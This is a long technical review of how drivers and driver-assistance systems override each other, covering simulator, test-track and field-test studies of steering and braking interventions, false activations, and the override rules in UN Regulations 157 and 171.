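A driver and a system can attempt different manoeuvres, or the same manoeuvre along different paths. Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, compared these two kinds of conflict in a simulation with no human participants. They modelled a driver's body, including the shoulders and elbows, and had it overtake another vehicle while a motor also turned the wheel. The motor could apply up to 5 newton-metres of torque, which the modelled driver could overpower.

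In the manoeuvre conflict, the driver tried to overtake while the system steered to stay in the lane. The researchers give the example of a vehicle in the driver's blind spot that only the system has detected. In the path conflict, both steered to overtake, but the system reacted sooner and steered more sharply. The researchers ran each condition with the driver's arms relaxed and with them tense. The table shows the larger of the two position errors, measured from the intended overtaking path, and how far the torque at the right shoulder differed from its usual level.

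| Condition | Largest position error | Shoulder strain, relaxed driver | Shoulder strain, tense driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.34 m | 4.0 N·m | 5.9 N·m |
| Shared control, no conflict | 0.25 m | 1.1 N·m | 3.1 N·m |
| Path conflict | 0.19 m | 4.1 N·m | 8.0 N·m |
| Manoeuvre conflict | 0.64 m | 15.1 N·m | 16.8 N·m |

The path conflict strained the driver more than shared control without conflict did, yet the car followed the intended path more closely. The more aggressive system tracked that path better, so an engineer who measured only the car's position would think the driver and system were cooperating well.

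The manoeuvre conflict strained the driver far more, but both versions of the driver still overtook, so the 0.64-metre error was a disturbance during the move into the next lane. If a car had been in the blind spot, the motor's resistance would have made the lane change harder and less steady but would not have prevented it.

The motor reached its 5 newton-metre limit in both kinds of conflict, so a system could not tell from peak torque alone whether a driver wanted a gentler lane change or was steering into an occupied lane. It would need to compare the driver's steering with several possible manoeuvres, as the models of intent described earlier do.

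The modelled arms kept the same settings, but a real driver who felt the wheel resist might relax, tense up or look around. The simulation therefore shows the physical result if a driver persists, but not how many drivers would persist.

Engineers can reduce path conflicts by making the system steer more like the individual driver. Mbanisi and colleagues cite a study by De Jonge and colleagues in which this reduced both the conflicts and the forces on the wheel. Personalised steering would help little when the driver has not noticed another car, because the driver and the system would still be trying to reach different lanes.

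### Interrupting a correct manoeuvre

A driver may override a system that is already avoiding the hazard correctly. *Do you trust me?* (2023) describes a test-track study of how often this happens. Each of the 36 participants sat in the driver's seat of a car that seemed to have Level 3 automation, but an experimenter in the back seat was secretly driving it with a second set of controls (the "Wizard of Oz" method).

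After about two hours on public roads, the participants moved to the test track. They followed another vehicle at 45 mph until it revealed a cardboard box in the lane. The car braked to a stop before the box for some participants and steered around it for others. Both manoeuvres were moderate, at about 0.3 times the acceleration due to gravity.

Only two participants intervened, both safely, by pressing the brake pedal. One interrupted the automatic braking and steered around the box, as the vehicle in front had done. The driver and the system had both detected the hazard but responded with different manoeuvres. The other participant pressed the brake while the car was steering around the box, then continued along much the same path.

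Twelve of the 34 participants with usable video were looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre began, and none of them intervened. In all, 11 participants reached for the wheel.

Two interventions are too few to show that interrupting an automatic manoeuvre is generally safe. With 36 participants, the result is compatible with a true intervention rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The participants also knew that someone in the back could take control if necessary, which may have made them less likely to intervene.

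Simulator studies have found more interventions. *Do you trust me?* cites work by Becker and colleagues in which, when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, 15.7% to 25.5% of drivers intervened, sometimes causing a collision. In a study by Karakaya and Bengler, over half intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state. Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka (2023) found that many drivers intervened when a simulated Level 3 car steered away from an imminent collision. Harsher manoeuvres and shorter distances probably explain part of the difference, since they give drivers more reason to doubt the car and less time to watch what it is doing.

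Drivers can also fail to override the system when they should, and giving them priority does not prevent a crash if they expect the car to act. *Do you trust me?* cites two studies of Level 2 driving in which some participants hit an object despite having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

### Overriding by accident

A driver can block an automatic manoeuvre without meaning to by holding the wheel still. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) put 40 people in a simulator where the car steered automatically during an unavoidable collision. Most held on to the wheel. On a second drive, the experimenters told them to hold it loosely, and significantly fewer held it strongly.

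A startled driver who grips the wheel resists the system as effectively as one who has decided to go straight, so a controller that yields when the driver's arms are stiff would yield to both.

Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, measured the consequences of drivers and systems overriding each other. In their first experiment, participants drove a simulator at 100 km/h. A vehicle suddenly appeared 2.1 seconds ahead, too close to avoid by braking alone, and 0.7 seconds later the system steered left with up to 9.9 newton-metres of torque. Some drivers first received a warning, either two short tugs to the left on the wheel or a beep. On a later drive, the system swerved for no reason while traffic approached in the other lane.

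Their second experiment used a real car on a test track with steer-by-wire, in which electronics connect the steering wheel to the road wheels. This let the car ignore the driver's steering for the first 0.5 seconds of the manoeuvre. For the next 0.3 seconds the driver could regain control by steering the other way, and after that the car returned control regardless. The car was travelling at 50 km/h when the obstacle appeared and at 30 km/h when the false alarm came.

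| Experiment and type of steering | Drivers who avoided the obstacle | Drivers who controlled the false swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: driver alone | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Simulator: automatic steering | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Simulator: automatic steering after tugs on the wheel | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Simulator: automatic steering after a beep | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Track: driver alone | 0 of 15 | Not tested |
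| Track: automatic steering, driver connected | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Track: automatic steering, driver disconnected | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

On the track, disconnecting the driver prevented 14 collisions that connected drivers failed to avoid, but it also stopped all 15 drivers from correcting a needless swerve. The swerve moved the car sideways by an average of 1.82 metres in a lane 3.2 metres wide, compared with 0.17 metres when the driver stayed connected. The 0.3 seconds in which drivers could regain control came too late to keep the car in its lane.

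These results give a rough idea of how reliable such a system would have to be. Suppose a share *f* of its swerves are false, and that leaving the lane in a false swerve is as bad as hitting the obstacle. The share of activations that end badly is then *(1 − f)/15 + f* if the system disconnects the driver and *1 − f* if it keeps the driver connected. Disconnecting is better when *f* is below 14/29, or about 48%.

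That is harder to achieve than it may sound, because real emergencies are rare. If a car needs to swerve once in 500,000 kilometres, one false swerve over the same distance brings *f* to 50%. The limit would also be much lower on a road where a false swerve puts the car in front of oncoming traffic.

In the simulator, drivers controlled the false swerve significantly better when the car warned them with tugs on the wheel than with a beep, perhaps because the tugs indicated the direction of the coming movement. The number of collisions avoided didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of automatic steering, but with ten drivers in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

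### Blocking a lane change into an unseen car

It is riskier for a system to steer a car out of its lane than to keep it from leaving. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) studied a system that keeps the car in its lane, in a situation very similar to the blind-spot case. Over a month, 42 people drove a simulator at 80 km/h and repeatedly overtook slower vehicles. Sometimes another car was in or near the blind spot. If the driver turned the wheel more than about 5 degrees towards that car, the system intervened.

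The system could intervene in two ways. If the front of the other car was visible through the driver's side of the view ahead, the system used "soft" authority. It sounded an alarm and raised the steering torque from 1.5 to 5 newton-metres, which made the wheel harder to turn but still let the driver push through. If the other car was entirely in the blind spot, the system used "hard" authority, disconnecting the driver's steering and turning the driver's car away from the danger.

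This design gives the system more authority when the driver is less likely to know about the danger, as it should under the idea of informed intent. However, it relies on what the driver could see and doesn't check where the driver has looked, so a driver who had overlooked a visible car would meet only soft resistance.

Collisions fell significantly the first time people drove with the system. Their driving, trust in the system and understanding of it improved with further practice and training. The experiment was a favourable test of hard authority, because Muslim and Itoh set up the blind spot so that drivers couldn't see the car even by turning to look out of the side window. The study therefore couldn't measure the harm of blocking a driver who had seen the car and accepted the gap.

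The researchers also tested cars approaching quickly from behind, which drivers could see in their mirrors but might misjudge. A useful warning there would have to convey the other car's speed.

A weakness of systems that change their authority is that drivers need training to use them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, many collisions occurred when drivers and the system acted against each other because drivers misunderstood its levels of intervention. A driver who has learned to push through a stiff wheel may try the same when the wheel is disconnected.

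### Overriding unwanted braking

A driver who knows the road is clear needs a quick way to cancel emergency braking triggered by mistake. In *Analyzing the override strategy for collision avoidance functions*, a student thesis at the University of Gothenburg, Varghaei and Dehghani (2022) used machine learning to group recordings of driver behaviour and look for signs that the driver meant to override the brakes. Their strategy let drivers override unwanted braking an average of 0.5 seconds sooner. They say its effect on safety still needs to be verified.

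A car braking at 5 metres per second squared loses about 9 km/h in half a second, which could surprise a driver close behind. But a system that cancels unwanted braking sooner may also be quicker to cancel braking the driver needs. For example, a driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake produces a strong signal that looks like a deliberate override. Before adopting such a strategy, a manufacturer would therefore have to measure both how much it shortens unwanted braking and how much needed braking it cancels.

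### After the override

An override can leave the driver unsure whether they or the system is steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares two systems on sale. When a driver steers within the lane, Tesla's system switches off and stays off until the driver reactivates it. General Motors' system can turn back on by itself, but only once the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay.

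Owners tended to think their system had kept helping throughout such a manoeuvre, even when it hadn't. A driver who steers around a pothole and then relaxes may believe the car is following the lane when neither the driver nor the system is steering. An override can therefore cause harm several seconds after the conflict has ended.

### What the regulations allow

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance, and UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The Regulation 157 column follows the version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

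| Driver's action | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides steering assistance, with an effort of no more than 50 N | Overrides the system above a threshold of force and duration, which must vary with criteria that include the driver's attentiveness |
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which stays off until the driver takes separate action | Overrides speed control and starts a request for the driver to take over |
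| Pressing the accelerator | Overrides speed control if the driver asks for more acceleration than the system | May override speed control, and starts a request for the driver to take over |
| Any action that would cause a collision | The system must aim to avoid the collision but may not limit the driver's ability to intervene | The system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects an imminent collision risk |

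Fifty newtons is about the force needed to hold up a 5-kilogram weight. Applied at the rim of a 38-centimetre steering wheel, like the one in Muslim and Itoh's simulator, it produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. The 5 newton-metre motor that Mbanisi and colleagues simulated would be well within the 50-newton limit, and the 9.9 newton-metres that Hesse and colleagues used would be just above it. The limit applies to continuous Level 2 assistance, not to separate emergency steering systems.

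The cap allows the system to resist the driver firmly. Manufacturers can also make the system yield to a very light touch, as George and colleagues did in their simulator. UNECE lets the system accept small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, without treating them as a full override.

Regulation 171 also sets out when a driver who has looked away counts as visually engaged again. The driver must look towards an area relevant to the driving task for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. The manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant at which times, but can't include the instrument panel. A 200-millisecond look may be a single fixation, which can show that the driver's eyes have returned to the road but hardly that the driver has found every vehicle on it.

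Under Regulation 157, the steering threshold for overriding the system must vary with criteria that include whether the driver is attentive at the time of the input. The regulation gives no numbers, so the manufacturer must choose the thresholds and justify them to the testers. An obvious design would let an attentive driver override with less force than an inattentive one.

A driver counts as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead, look at the rear-view mirrors, or point their head mainly towards the driving task. The driver in the blind-spot case would qualify by checking the mirror. The rule makes it harder for a driver who is reading to override the system by knocking the wheel, but it doesn't detect when a careful driver has missed something.

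The system's power to suppress the driver's input at least partly covers that gap. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but section 6.3 makes an exception when the system detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent collision risk, meaning a collision that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the risk has passed.

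The car must record each time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, although the order of events must be clear. In the track experiment by Hesse and colleagues, half a second without control decided the outcome, so a record this coarse might not show how long the driver was unable to steer. The required data also don't include where the driver was looking, which an investigator would need to know to judge whether the system had stopped a mistake or an informed decision.

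Regulators have continued to amend Regulation 171. The UN vehicle-rules forum had one set of changes on its agenda for November 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments*, 2025). A further revision, which covers system-initiated manoeuvres and strengthens driver monitoring, went to the forum's June 2026 session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that allowing more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

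In May 2026, the working party on automated vehicles also considered changes to the paragraphs that define visual disengagement and the 200-millisecond look. France proposed that manufacturers give testers a way to identify exactly when any system intervention begins. The proposals for Regulation 157 at the same session dealt with software identification and updates, not overrides.

In the United States, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in 2024. As issued, it requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. In some of its tests, the driver brakes too gently and the system has to brake harder. This is a mild override, because the driver and the system are both slowing the car. The standard also tests for false activations, for example by driving the car over a steel plate in the road.

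### The case for driver priority

One argument for letting the driver prevail is that, under Regulation 171, a driver using Level 2 assistance remains responsible for the car. It seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a crash after taking away their means of preventing it.

However, a driver who is responsible for the car can still be unaware of another car in the blind spot, and few drivers would want the system to let them hit it. Drivers can also accept a limit in advance, as they do when they buy a car with emergency braking. The argument is even weaker under Regulation 157, because the system is driving and the person may have had no reason to watch the road.

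Sensor errors are a stronger argument against letting the system overrule the driver, who may have seen a motorcyclist that the sensors missed. Even accurate sensors may not be enough, because the system also has to predict what will happen next. A Swedish project funded by Vinnova, the national innovation agency, concluded that the limited ability to predict how a conflict will develop was a fundamental weakness of collision avoidance by steering.

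The driver's reaction to a warning can reveal some of these errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the system's reports of a car alongside are correct. Suppose also that drivers keep steering after a warning 10% of the time when the car is real, and 90% of the time when they can see that the lane is empty. If a driver keeps steering, the two explanations are equally likely, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and the system's confidence that the car is real should fall from 90% to 50%.

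The argument against driver priority is that drivers make errors too, and often have no time to respond to a warning. In the track experiment, the car began to swerve 1.6 seconds before it would have reached the obstacle, and none of the 15 drivers who stayed connected avoided the obstacle. Driver priority works best when the driver has time to look again.

Trust is another reason to let the driver override the system. Muslim and Itoh warn that systems with more authority can surprise drivers, who may then distrust or resist them. A driver who switches the system off loses its help on every later journey. However, in Muslim and Itoh's experiment, participants' trust in a system that sometimes took over completely grew with experience. The participants had training and repeated practice, which most car buyers do not get.

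### The case for resisting an unaware driver

The main argument for resistance is that it can serve the driver's goal of changing lanes safely, even while it opposes the driver's steering. Muslim and Itoh found that collisions fell, which suggests that resistance can help drivers in practice.

It is hard for the system to know that the driver is unaware of a car. Suppose the system's report of a car is 90% reliable, and it estimates a 70% chance that the driver has missed the car if it is there. The chance that the driver is steering towards a car they haven't seen is then 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the system would be resisting a driver who had accepted the gap or who could see that the lane was empty. The 70% estimate might also be inaccurate, since awareness models are often wrong.

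A supporter of resistance can answer that the two mistakes are seldom equally serious. Holding a car in a clear lane for two seconds may make the driver miss an exit, while letting it move over may cause a crash. This is a good reason for the system to resist lane changes more readily than it starts swerves, because a swerve takes the car into a space the driver hasn't chosen.

The answer assumes that the current lane is clear. If the sensors have missed a motorcyclist ahead, two seconds of resistance could be fatal. The system should therefore yield sooner to a sudden, hard turn, particularly if the driver is also braking. A slow, ordinary turn after the indicator has come on is more likely to be a planned lane change, so the system has more reason to resist it.

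At Level 2, these arguments favour a clear warning and firm but brief resistance that the driver can overpower. Some confident drivers will push through and hit a car they haven't seen, as the simulation by Mbanisi and colleagues suggests. Accepting these crashes is justified while false activations remain hard to rule out, because the driver needs to be able to correct the system.

At Level 3, the system has been monitoring the road continuously, but the driver may not have been. The driver's first movement of the wheel is therefore weaker evidence of a hazard that the sensors have missed. This makes it easier to justify letting the system temporarily suppress that movement.

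## What field operational tests found

The override experiments took place mostly in simulators and on test tracks, where researchers staged emergencies. In a field operational test, people drive instrumented vehicles on their own trips for weeks or months, and emergencies are rare. These tests show how often warnings and interventions occur in everyday driving, how many are mistaken, and how drivers change their habits in response.

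### How a field test works

*Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report* (Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues, 2010) describes a test lasting about a year, in which 108 Michigan drivers each borrowed one of 16 Honda Accords for 40 days. The car warned them if they were closing on a vehicle ahead, drifting out of their lane, moving into an occupied lane or approaching a curve too fast. Lights in the door mirrors also showed when a vehicle was in the blind spot or approaching it.

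The test worked as follows:

1. For the first 12 days, the baseline period, the car gave no warnings but recorded each one that it would have given.
2. For the next 28 days, the driver received the warnings.
3. Throughout both periods, the car logged its speed, its position in the lane, the driver's use of the indicator and the distance to other vehicles. Five cameras filmed the road, the driver's face and the cabin.
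4. Researchers compared each driver's behaviour in the two periods.
5. Human coders watched clips of the warnings and noted what the logs could not show, such as what had set off the warning and whether the driver was looking ahead.

A separate team did the coding, which covered 16,915 clips according to *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (Nodine, Lam and colleagues, 2011).

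Comparing drivers with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people. But the baseline always came first, so some changes may have come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car. Only three crashes happened in 213,309 miles, too few to measure the system's effect on crashes directly. Nodine and colleagues therefore used near crashes to estimate that fitting the system to all light vehicles in the United States would prevent between 162,000 and 788,000 crashes a year.

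### How often the warnings were right

Drivers heard about eight warnings per 100 miles. Both teams estimated how many were false, for example because the car hadn't left its lane or the object ahead was a roadside sign.

| Warning | Warnings per 100 miles | Mistaken, according to Sayer and colleagues | Mistaken, according to Nodine and colleagues' coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift out of lane, space clear | 5.9 | 6% | 14% |
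| Drift towards a vehicle or obstacle | 1.1 | 8% | 5% |
| Lane change into an occupied lane | 0.6 | 3% | 14% |
| Curve too fast | 0.4 | 25% | 22% |
| Vehicle ahead | 0.4 | 53% | 50% |

For drift warnings, Sayer and colleagues relied partly on the confidence level of the lane tracker's readings. The coders could also catch high-confidence readings that were wrong, such as when the tracker had tracked a stripe of snow as a lane marking. Of the drift warnings they checked that involved a clear space, 58% were mistaken on snowy or slushy roads, compared with 11% on dry roads.

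Forward warnings were much more accurate for moving objects than for stationary ones. Coders found that 88% of warnings about moving objects concerned something in the car's path, compared with 8% of warnings about stationary objects.

A correct warning can be useless to a driver who already knows about the danger. Drivers braked or steered within five seconds of only 18% of the valid warnings. Some of the rest may have needed no response, because the driver had the situation under control or the warning came early. Drivers rated the warnings' helpfulness 5.5 out of 7 on average, and 82% felt the system made their driving safer. But a third said it gave nuisance warnings too often. These ratings cover a month of driving, so they don't show what share of individual warnings drivers found useful.

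Drivers' behaviour changed in several ways once the warnings were on, according to Sayer and colleagues:

| Measure | Baseline | Warnings on |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per 100 miles | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| Average length of a lane departure | 1.98 s | 1.66 s |
| Lane changes without the indicator | 18.6% | 6.0% |
| Share of time following within one second of the vehicle ahead | 21% | 24% |

The lane departures in the table exclude lane changes, because a departure counted only if the car returned to its original lane. Departures fell by more than half in the first week of warnings, then rose slightly. Nodine and colleagues defined departures differently and found a smaller fall, of 21%. They also found a smaller rise in indicator use, from 62% to 75% of lane changes.

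The shorter following distances may be a drawback of the system. Nodine and colleagues found that the average gap fell from 1.73 seconds in the baseline to 1.66 seconds in the second half of the warning period, a difference of about 2 metres at 30 metres per second. Drivers may have felt able to follow more closely because the car would warn them, but neither team could establish the reason.

### The indicator as a stand-in for intent

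The system couldn't observe what drivers intended, so it inferred their intent from the indicator. If the car crossed a lane marking without the indicator on, the system treated the movement as a drift and warned the driver. If the indicator was on, it treated the movement as a lane change and warned only if the next lane was occupied.

This rule fails when drivers change lanes without signalling. In the baseline period, 51% of the drift warnings for a clear space would have gone to drivers deliberately crossing the line to change lanes or steer around something. The system had detected the crossing correctly but misclassified the driver's intent. Some drivers later complained about these warnings on empty roads.

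Once the warnings were on, the deliberate share fell to 38%, and the total rate of these warnings fell from 11.2 to 5.8 per 100 miles. Combining the figures gives a rough idea of what changed:

| Cause of the warning | Baseline, per 100 miles | Warnings on, per 100 miles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate crossing without the indicator | 5.7 | 2.2 | 62% |
| Unintended drift or system error | 5.5 | 3.6 | 35% |

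About two-thirds of the total fall came from deliberate crossings, so much of the apparent improvement in lane keeping was probably drivers learning to use the indicator. This is still a benefit, because signalling tells other road users what the driver is about to do. It also made the system's rule more accurate, since a crossing without the indicator was now less likely to be deliberate.

The same increase in indicator use can distort a test's results. Sayer and colleagues reported that drivers changed lanes 12.6% more often with the system on, but they counted only lane changes in which the indicator had been on for at least a second. The share of lane changes made with the indicator on rose from 81.4% to 94%, which would by itself raise such a count by about 15%. Nodine and colleagues counted lane changes with and without the indicator and found no significant change. The increase that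 Sayer and colleagues reported may therefore have come entirely from more frequent signalling.

A Dutch test may have overstated how much lane departure warnings improved steering. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, tested 20 cars with the warnings in normal traffic for five months. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports in *Dutch Field Operational Test experience with "The Assisted Driver"* (2008) that unintentional lane crossings fell by 35% on secondary roads and 30% on motorways. The warning system classified a crossing as unintentional if the indicator was off. If the researchers used the same definition, a driver who started signalling before every lane change would have improved the result without steering any better. The department also notes that drivers kept a better course to avoid the warnings, so some of the improvement was probably real.

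Even when the indicator correctly shows the driver's intent, it doesn't show what the driver knows. Sayer and colleagues counted a lane-change warning as valid if the next lane was occupied, even if the driver was waiting for a space to open or timing the move to slot in behind a faster passing car. Some of these drivers must have known about the other vehicle, yet they received the same warning as a driver who had missed it.

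The test recorded many situations like the blind-spot case. Of 1,270 valid lane-change warnings researchers analysed, 40% involved a vehicle detected only in the area from the pillar behind the front door to about 3 metres behind the car. Another 24% involved a vehicle detected only further back, approaching in the next lane.

The curve warning system sometimes misjudged where the driver was going. It used a map to look for curves ahead, so at a fork it had to predict which way the driver would go. On motorways, 24% of the curve warnings came as the driver passed a fork, such as an exit, because the system had treated the curve of the slip road as part of the route when the driver was going straight on.

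### How drivers adapt

Whether a system makes drivers signal more or less depends on what it rewards. The European project euroFOT ran from 2008 to 2012 and collected data from almost 1,000 vehicles and around 1,200 drivers over more than 35 million kilometres. According to its *Final Report*, drivers used the indicator slightly more when they had lane departure warnings, and slightly less when they had blind-spot information but no lane departure warnings.

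One explanation is that lane departure warnings annoy drivers who change lanes without signaling, which gives them a reason to signal that a blind-spot light does not. Drivers who see that the light is off may even feel less need to signal. Whatever the reason, failure to signal can mean different things in cars with different equipment, so a model trained on one group of cars could be wrong about drivers' intent in another.

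The two projects also found opposite effects on following distance. In euroFOT, drivers kept longer gaps when using forward collision warnings together with adaptive cruise control. The cruise control probably explains much of the difference, because it keeps a gap automatically. Drivers in the American test had to keep the gap themselves.

Drivers may turn to other tasks when automation frees their attention. Car drivers in euroFOT were three times as likely to do a visual secondary task, such as reading a map or looking at a passenger, when they used adaptive cruise control with collision warnings. euroFOT found no such difference during incidents, which suggests that drivers chose quiet moments to look away. In the American test, where the system only warned drivers, neither secondary tasks nor looking away from the road increased significantly.

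These field tests covered warnings, emergency braking and cruise control, but not Level 2 systems that steer continuously, so they offer little direct evidence about shared steering. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* followed people through five drives with partial automation. In one of its experiments, drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share did not change significantly from drive to drive. Drivers who had experienced the system's limits spent more time looking at the instrument cluster than those who hadn't. Drivers can therefore change what they look at while their total time looking away stays the same.

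### False and unneeded activations in trucks

Svenson, Grove and colleagues recorded 150 American tractor-trailers on normal delivery routes for *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*. Each truck had one of two brands of crash-avoidance system, and half also had lane departure warnings. The researchers report a total distance of 2.9 million miles in their summary but over 2.4 million in the main text.

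The systems activated 885,241 times. The researchers examined 6,000 activations, including every recorded case of automatic braking, and sorted them into three groups. An activation was "needed" if the driver had to react at once, "advisory" if the vehicle or lane crossing was real but the driver didn't have to react immediately, and "false" if the system responded to something irrelevant, such as a bridge. Each cell gives the figure for brand A, then brand B.

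| Activation | Needed | Advisory | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 31%, 60% | 68%, 13% | 0.4%, 27% |
| Urgent warning of a collision | 9%, 15% | 87%, 70% | 4%, 15% |
| Warning of a short following distance | 0.6%, 0.1% | 97%, 99% | 3%, 0.7% |
| Warning of a stationary object | 0%, 0% | 2%, 3% | 98%, 97% |
| Lane departure warning | 22%, 34% | 76%, 65% | 2%, 1% |

The lane departure warnings were almost always technically correct, but most went to drivers who were crossing the line on purpose. To avoid these warnings, the system would need a better estimate of the driver's intent. Better cameras would help little, because the system was already detecting the crossings correctly.

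Intent also helps to explain the advisory braking. In 81% of these cases, the truck was approaching or passing a slower vehicle, and the driver seemed to be aware of it. A driver who plans to overtake may close in on the vehicle ahead before changing lane. The system detects the shrinking gap and brakes, although the driver already plans to avoid the collision by changing lane. In 71% of the cases where braking was needed, the cause was something the other driver did, such as cutting in or slowing down.

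Brand B's false-braking rate of 27% is uncertain because it is based on only 30 automatic brakings, eight of which were false. Those eight lasted an average of 0.29 seconds and slowed the truck by about 3 mph, compared with 11 mph when braking was needed. Across both brands, nine of the 264 automatic brakings were false. Averages can also hide large differences between drivers. One driver had 64 automatic brakings, all for real vehicles, while no other driver using the same brand had more than nine.

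Truck drivers could press a button, intended for roads with unclear markings, to turn off lane departure warnings for up to 15 minutes. About 13% of drivers pressed it more than twice an hour, and some pressed it again whenever the system came back on. Others pressed it because the warning, a loud imitation of a rumble strip, would wake a colleague sleeping in the cab. A system that treated each press as evidence of poor lane markings would have misinterpreted both groups.

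The drivers using brand A also shortened their following distance in their first weeks in the study, by no more than about a quarter of a second on average. Svenson and colleagues caution that weather, traffic and routes changed over the same period. They compared later weeks with earlier ones rather than with unassisted driving, so the change may have had nothing to do with the technology.

### What would have happened without the system

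When a driver brakes after a warning and no crash follows, the recording doesn't show whether the warning prevented one, because the driver may have been about to brake anyway. It also doesn't show whether the driver would have reacted in time when the system brakes first.

During the silent baseline in the American test, drivers braked on average 1.03 seconds after a forward warning would have sounded. When they could hear the warnings, they braked after 0.58 seconds on average, and harder. The drivers who braked in the baseline had noticed the danger without help, so a warning would mainly have helped them brake about half a second sooner. This comparison doesn't show which drivers needed the warning.

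*An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour before and during real-world advanced emergency braking* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025) used the timing of each driver's reaction instead. The study had tens of thousands of recordings from Volvo and Renault trucks in France and Germany, each covering the three seconds before and after the truck began to brake automatically. The system first warned the driver, then usually braked gently, and braked hard only if the danger remained. Hard braking occurred in about 5% of cases.

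In about 75% of the recordings, the driver was already braking before the audible collision warning. Schindler and colleagues then examined 117 motorway cases in which the driver had not yet braked. In 59% of these, the driver reacted less than half a second after the warning. Earlier research put the shortest possible response to a warning at 0.52 seconds, so these drivers were probably responding to something else, such as the vehicle ahead slowing down or an earlier warning light.

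This suggests that many drivers knew about the danger before the audible warning. However, the trucks saved a recording only when automatic braking began, so the data omit cases in which a warning made the driver brake early enough to prevent it. The data therefore probably understate how often warnings work. The trucks also took only five readings a second, which makes the half-second cut-off imprecise.

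The researchers classified 57% of the 117 drivers as "out of the loop" because they took at least a second to lift off the accelerator or brake after the vehicle ahead began to slow. There was no video of the cab to check this, and a slow reaction could mean that the driver was distracted, thought the situation was harmless or trusted the truck to brake. In about 31% of cases, the driver was pressing the accelerator before the warning and kept pressing it afterwards. The pedal data look the same for a deliberate override as for a failure to notice anything.

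Another approach is to calculate what would have happened if the driver hadn't reacted. Betschinske and Peters (2025) developed a way to do this in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. Their method classifies each activation of an emergency braking system as true or false:

1. It takes the moment at which the system predicted a collision.
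2. It keeps the other road user's recorded movement.
3. It moves the car along its recorded path, but with the acceleration it had at the moment of the prediction, as if the driver had paid no attention to the danger.
4. If the two would have collided, it classifies the activation as true. Otherwise, it classifies it as false.

Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 50 km/h, 20 metres behind a stationary van, and the driver brakes and stops in time. The recording shows no collision, but without the braking the car would have reached the van in 1.4 seconds, so the method classifies the activation as true.

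If the driver had instead steered around the van, the method would have classified the activation as false, because it keeps the recorded path and so assumes that an inattentive driver would have steered around the van too. Betschinske and Peters accept errors in this direction to avoid counting false activations as true. But an engineer who used these labels to make the system brake less often could remove some activations that drivers needed.

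The researchers tested the method on drone recordings of German traffic, using a simple simulated braking system. Three engineers also rated whether the activation was justified in each of the 204 usable events, and all three agreed on 73% of them. On average, their ratings were closer to the method's answers than to one another's. This makes the method a useful check on human coding, which the other field studies depended on, but nobody has yet shown that it works with the less accurate sensor data from a real field test.

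The method labelled 36 events as true. In at least 18 of them, a very slight change in speed would have prevented the collision, so an attentive driver could easily have avoided it. The method tests whether an inattentive driver would have crashed. To decide whether a particular driver needed help, an engineer would also have to know whether that driver was inattentive.

### Awareness of particular objects

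Each of these field tests used an indirect measure of whether a driver knew about a particular vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.

In the American car test, coders recorded whether the driver had looked away from the road ahead for at least 1.5 seconds in the five seconds before a warning. This happened in 7% of the clips. The measure can identify some distracted drivers, but not those who looked at a vehicle without noticing it. Drivers also agreed, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, that the system had made them more aware of the traffic around them, but they couldn't report vehicles they had never noticed.

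In the truck study, the researchers sometimes judged from video that a driver seemed aware of the vehicle ahead. This judgment is about awareness of a particular object, but it is an observer's impression, based partly on how smoothly the driver approached. A distracted driver who happened to close in gradually could give the same impression.

Sayer and colleagues inferred from lane position that drivers' awareness of vehicles beside them is rather high. On average, drivers positioned their car 16.4 centimetres further left when there was a vehicle beside them on the right, and 10.7 centimetres further right when there was one on the left. The inference is plausible, but an average can't show whether every driver was aware. The average would also be 16.4 centimetres if 80% of drivers moved over by 20.5 centimetres and the other 20% noticed nothing and stayed where they were. An assistance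 system would need to recognise the drivers who hadn't noticed.

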